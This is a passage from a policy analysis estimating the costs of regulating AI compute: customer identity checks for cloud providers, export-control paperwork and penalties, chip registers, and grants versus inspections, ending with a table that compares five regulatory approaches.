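A large provider would probably have to update its procedures more thoroughly than this table assumes, which would narrow the gap. The cost would still be a serious problem for a reseller with ten new foreign customers. At roughly $50 an hour, $699 would rent a server with eight B200 chips for about 14 hours. The reseller might absorb that cost for a customer who rented the server all year, but not for one who wanted it for an afternoon.

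In banking, the costs of such checks also fall more heavily on small firms. In 2020, GAO reviewed the anti-money-laundering costs of 11 American banks and found that their direct costs for 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. The sample is too small to represent the whole industry, but the pattern is consistent with the fixed costs in the cloud proposal.

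Commerce decided against exempting small providers because malicious customers could go to the exempt firms. To reduce small providers' costs, it would instead let each one fit its programme to its size and risks. A firm that only resold another company's computing could adopt that company's programme by agreement, which would save much of the $9,440 cost of writing its own. A provider could also apply for an exemption by showing that it had good measures to prevent abuse of its service.

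Shared programmes seem the best option for small compute resellers. The largest providers could write the procedures and supply the software, and the resellers could collect the documents. This would still take up the resellers' time and make them more dependent on the companies that supply them.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Department put the government's own cost at $409,200 a year, based on 500 notifications from providers, each read by two officials for ten hours. Those numbers do not give that total:

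500 × 2 × 10 × $102.30 = $1,023,000

The published figure would be right if each official spent four hours on a notification instead of the assumed ten. If all 1,837 firms sent a notification and each official did spend ten hours on it, the cost would be about $3.8 million.

None of these totals includes inspections or prosecutions. Suppose 1,812 small providers could each save $10,495 a year by ignoring the rule, and each could pay a penalty of at most $100,000. To deter them, the regulator would need about 190 inspections a year, which would cost about $0.8 million at 40 hours each. That would nearly double the corrected government estimate but would still be small compared with the cost to industry.

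The benefits are even less certain. The Department said it lacked the data to value them in dollars. Clean-water policy has the same problem. The USDA Economic Research Service noted in 1999 that many of that policy's benefits occur outside markets that economists can easily observe. A low cost per customer therefore does not prove that the checks are worthwhile.

Some commenters doubted that the checks would work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, shared the government's aim but argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen were more favourable in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, calling the identity checks an important step despite their limitations, but they wanted to delay the reports on AI training until American allies had complementary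 rules. Persuading allies takes diplomats' time, which none of the cost estimates include.

### Paperwork and penalties in export control

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips adds due diligence, which can take much longer than the paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a separate rule from the same month, gives the agency's standard estimates of 29.7 minutes for a licence application and three minutes for an electronic export filing. At the $118 an hour that the KYC proposal used for an operations manager, completing a licence application costs about $58. Tracing a customer's owners through shell companies could cost far more.

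The rule also requires resellers to know which chips their foreign-made servers contain. US export law often ignores a small share of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot rely on this allowance when they know that covered chips are going to a prohibited use. This prevents a company from avoiding the rule by building American chips into a server abroad.

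BIS can punish foreign companies without fining them. It says it could put those involved in evasion on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, or temporarily bar exports to them. That threat could work even on a company that keeps its money where American courts can't seize it, and on a small foreign operator that plans to replace its hardware.

A company that BIS lists by mistake can request removal or changes, but the agency estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare, which would be a considerable burden for a business with one technician. Until 10 January 2027, listing one company also does not automatically restrict the rest of its corporate group, because BIS has suspended a 2025 rule that extends the restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates.

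The same paperwork estimate gives a rough idea of what enforcing a register of small AI sites would cost. If the annual notice took as long as a licence application, an operator would save $58 by not filing. The regulator would need about 290 inspections a year across 5,000 sites to offset that saving with a $1,000 penalty, or about 15 with a $20,000 penalty. A short form is therefore cheap to enforce against operators whose only reason to ignore it is the work involved. Operators who want to stay hidden have a much larger reason not to file, and so would honest operators if filing led to new taxes or frequent inspections.

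### What voluntary control costs

Governments could instead leave small operators unregulated and pay them to improve their security. The farm-runoff grants suggest that this might cost more than inspections. GAO reported that those grants averaged $200 million a year. Over twelve years, that would total $2.4 billion, or nearly $7 million for each of the roughly 350 water bodies they helped to restore. This average is crude because the grants also paid for projects that had not yet produced results, and other funders shared the cost.

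Someone also has to supervise the grants. GAO found that three of the EPA's ten regional offices reviewed states' yearly plans in depth and influenced which projects went ahead, while three others had little or no involvement. The EPA had given its regional offices no guidance on overseeing the programmes.

A $20,000 security grant for each of 5,000 operators of small AI sites would cost $100 million, about 24 times the yearly cost of the 1,000 inspections. Unlike inspections, the grants would make operators such as hospitals safer from every attacker, including those abroad. Grants make sense when the operator might be a victim, and inspections when it might do harm.

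### The five approaches compared

In the table, **M** marks measured entries, **E** marks estimates by officials or researchers, and **R** marks conclusions from reasoning, including worked examples that use official wage figures. The costs are not directly comparable because some cover a whole programme and others cover only one task. The second row lists the cost to a small provider separately.

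| Approach | Whom it covers | Cost to the state | Cost to a small operator | Main loophole | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate only the largest developers and sites | A few frontier developers (R) | Few inspections, but expert staff and model tests (R) | No direct cost (R) | Dangerous models trained with less compute than the threshold (R) | Duties on whole companies that also count inference, plus tests of smaller models (R) |
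| Make compute providers check customers | 25 to 1,837 American providers under the 2024 proposal (E) | $0.4 million a year as published, or $1 million on the stated inputs, to read notifications only (E) | A form for a customer (R); about $6,600 a year plus $39 per account for a small provider (E) | Operators that own their machines or rent abroad (R) | Records of hardware sales and matching rules in other countries (R) |
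| Track the chips | Owners of registered accelerators (R) | About $1.2 million a year for 300 inspections, plus the register (R) | About $58 a year for a short notice, plus time for inspections (R) | Chips that are already untracked, including 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (E) | Old sales records, buy-backs and the replacement of ageing chips (R) |
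| Cap the total | Large developers under a training cap; every known operator under a group charge (R) | Low for reading meters, high for measuring harm (R) | Nothing under a training cap; possibly more than its servers are worth under a group charge (R) | Operators that move abroad or stay off the list (R) | Similar caps abroad and a complete register (R) |
| Regulate releases and uses | Developers that release models, and people who use them to do harm (R) | Tests, prosecutions and better defences; $100 million if 5,000 sites each received a $20,000 grant (R) | No special duty, but ordinary security costs (R) | Models published abroad and offenders nobody can identify (R) | Nothing closes it fully; stronger defences reduce the damage (R) |
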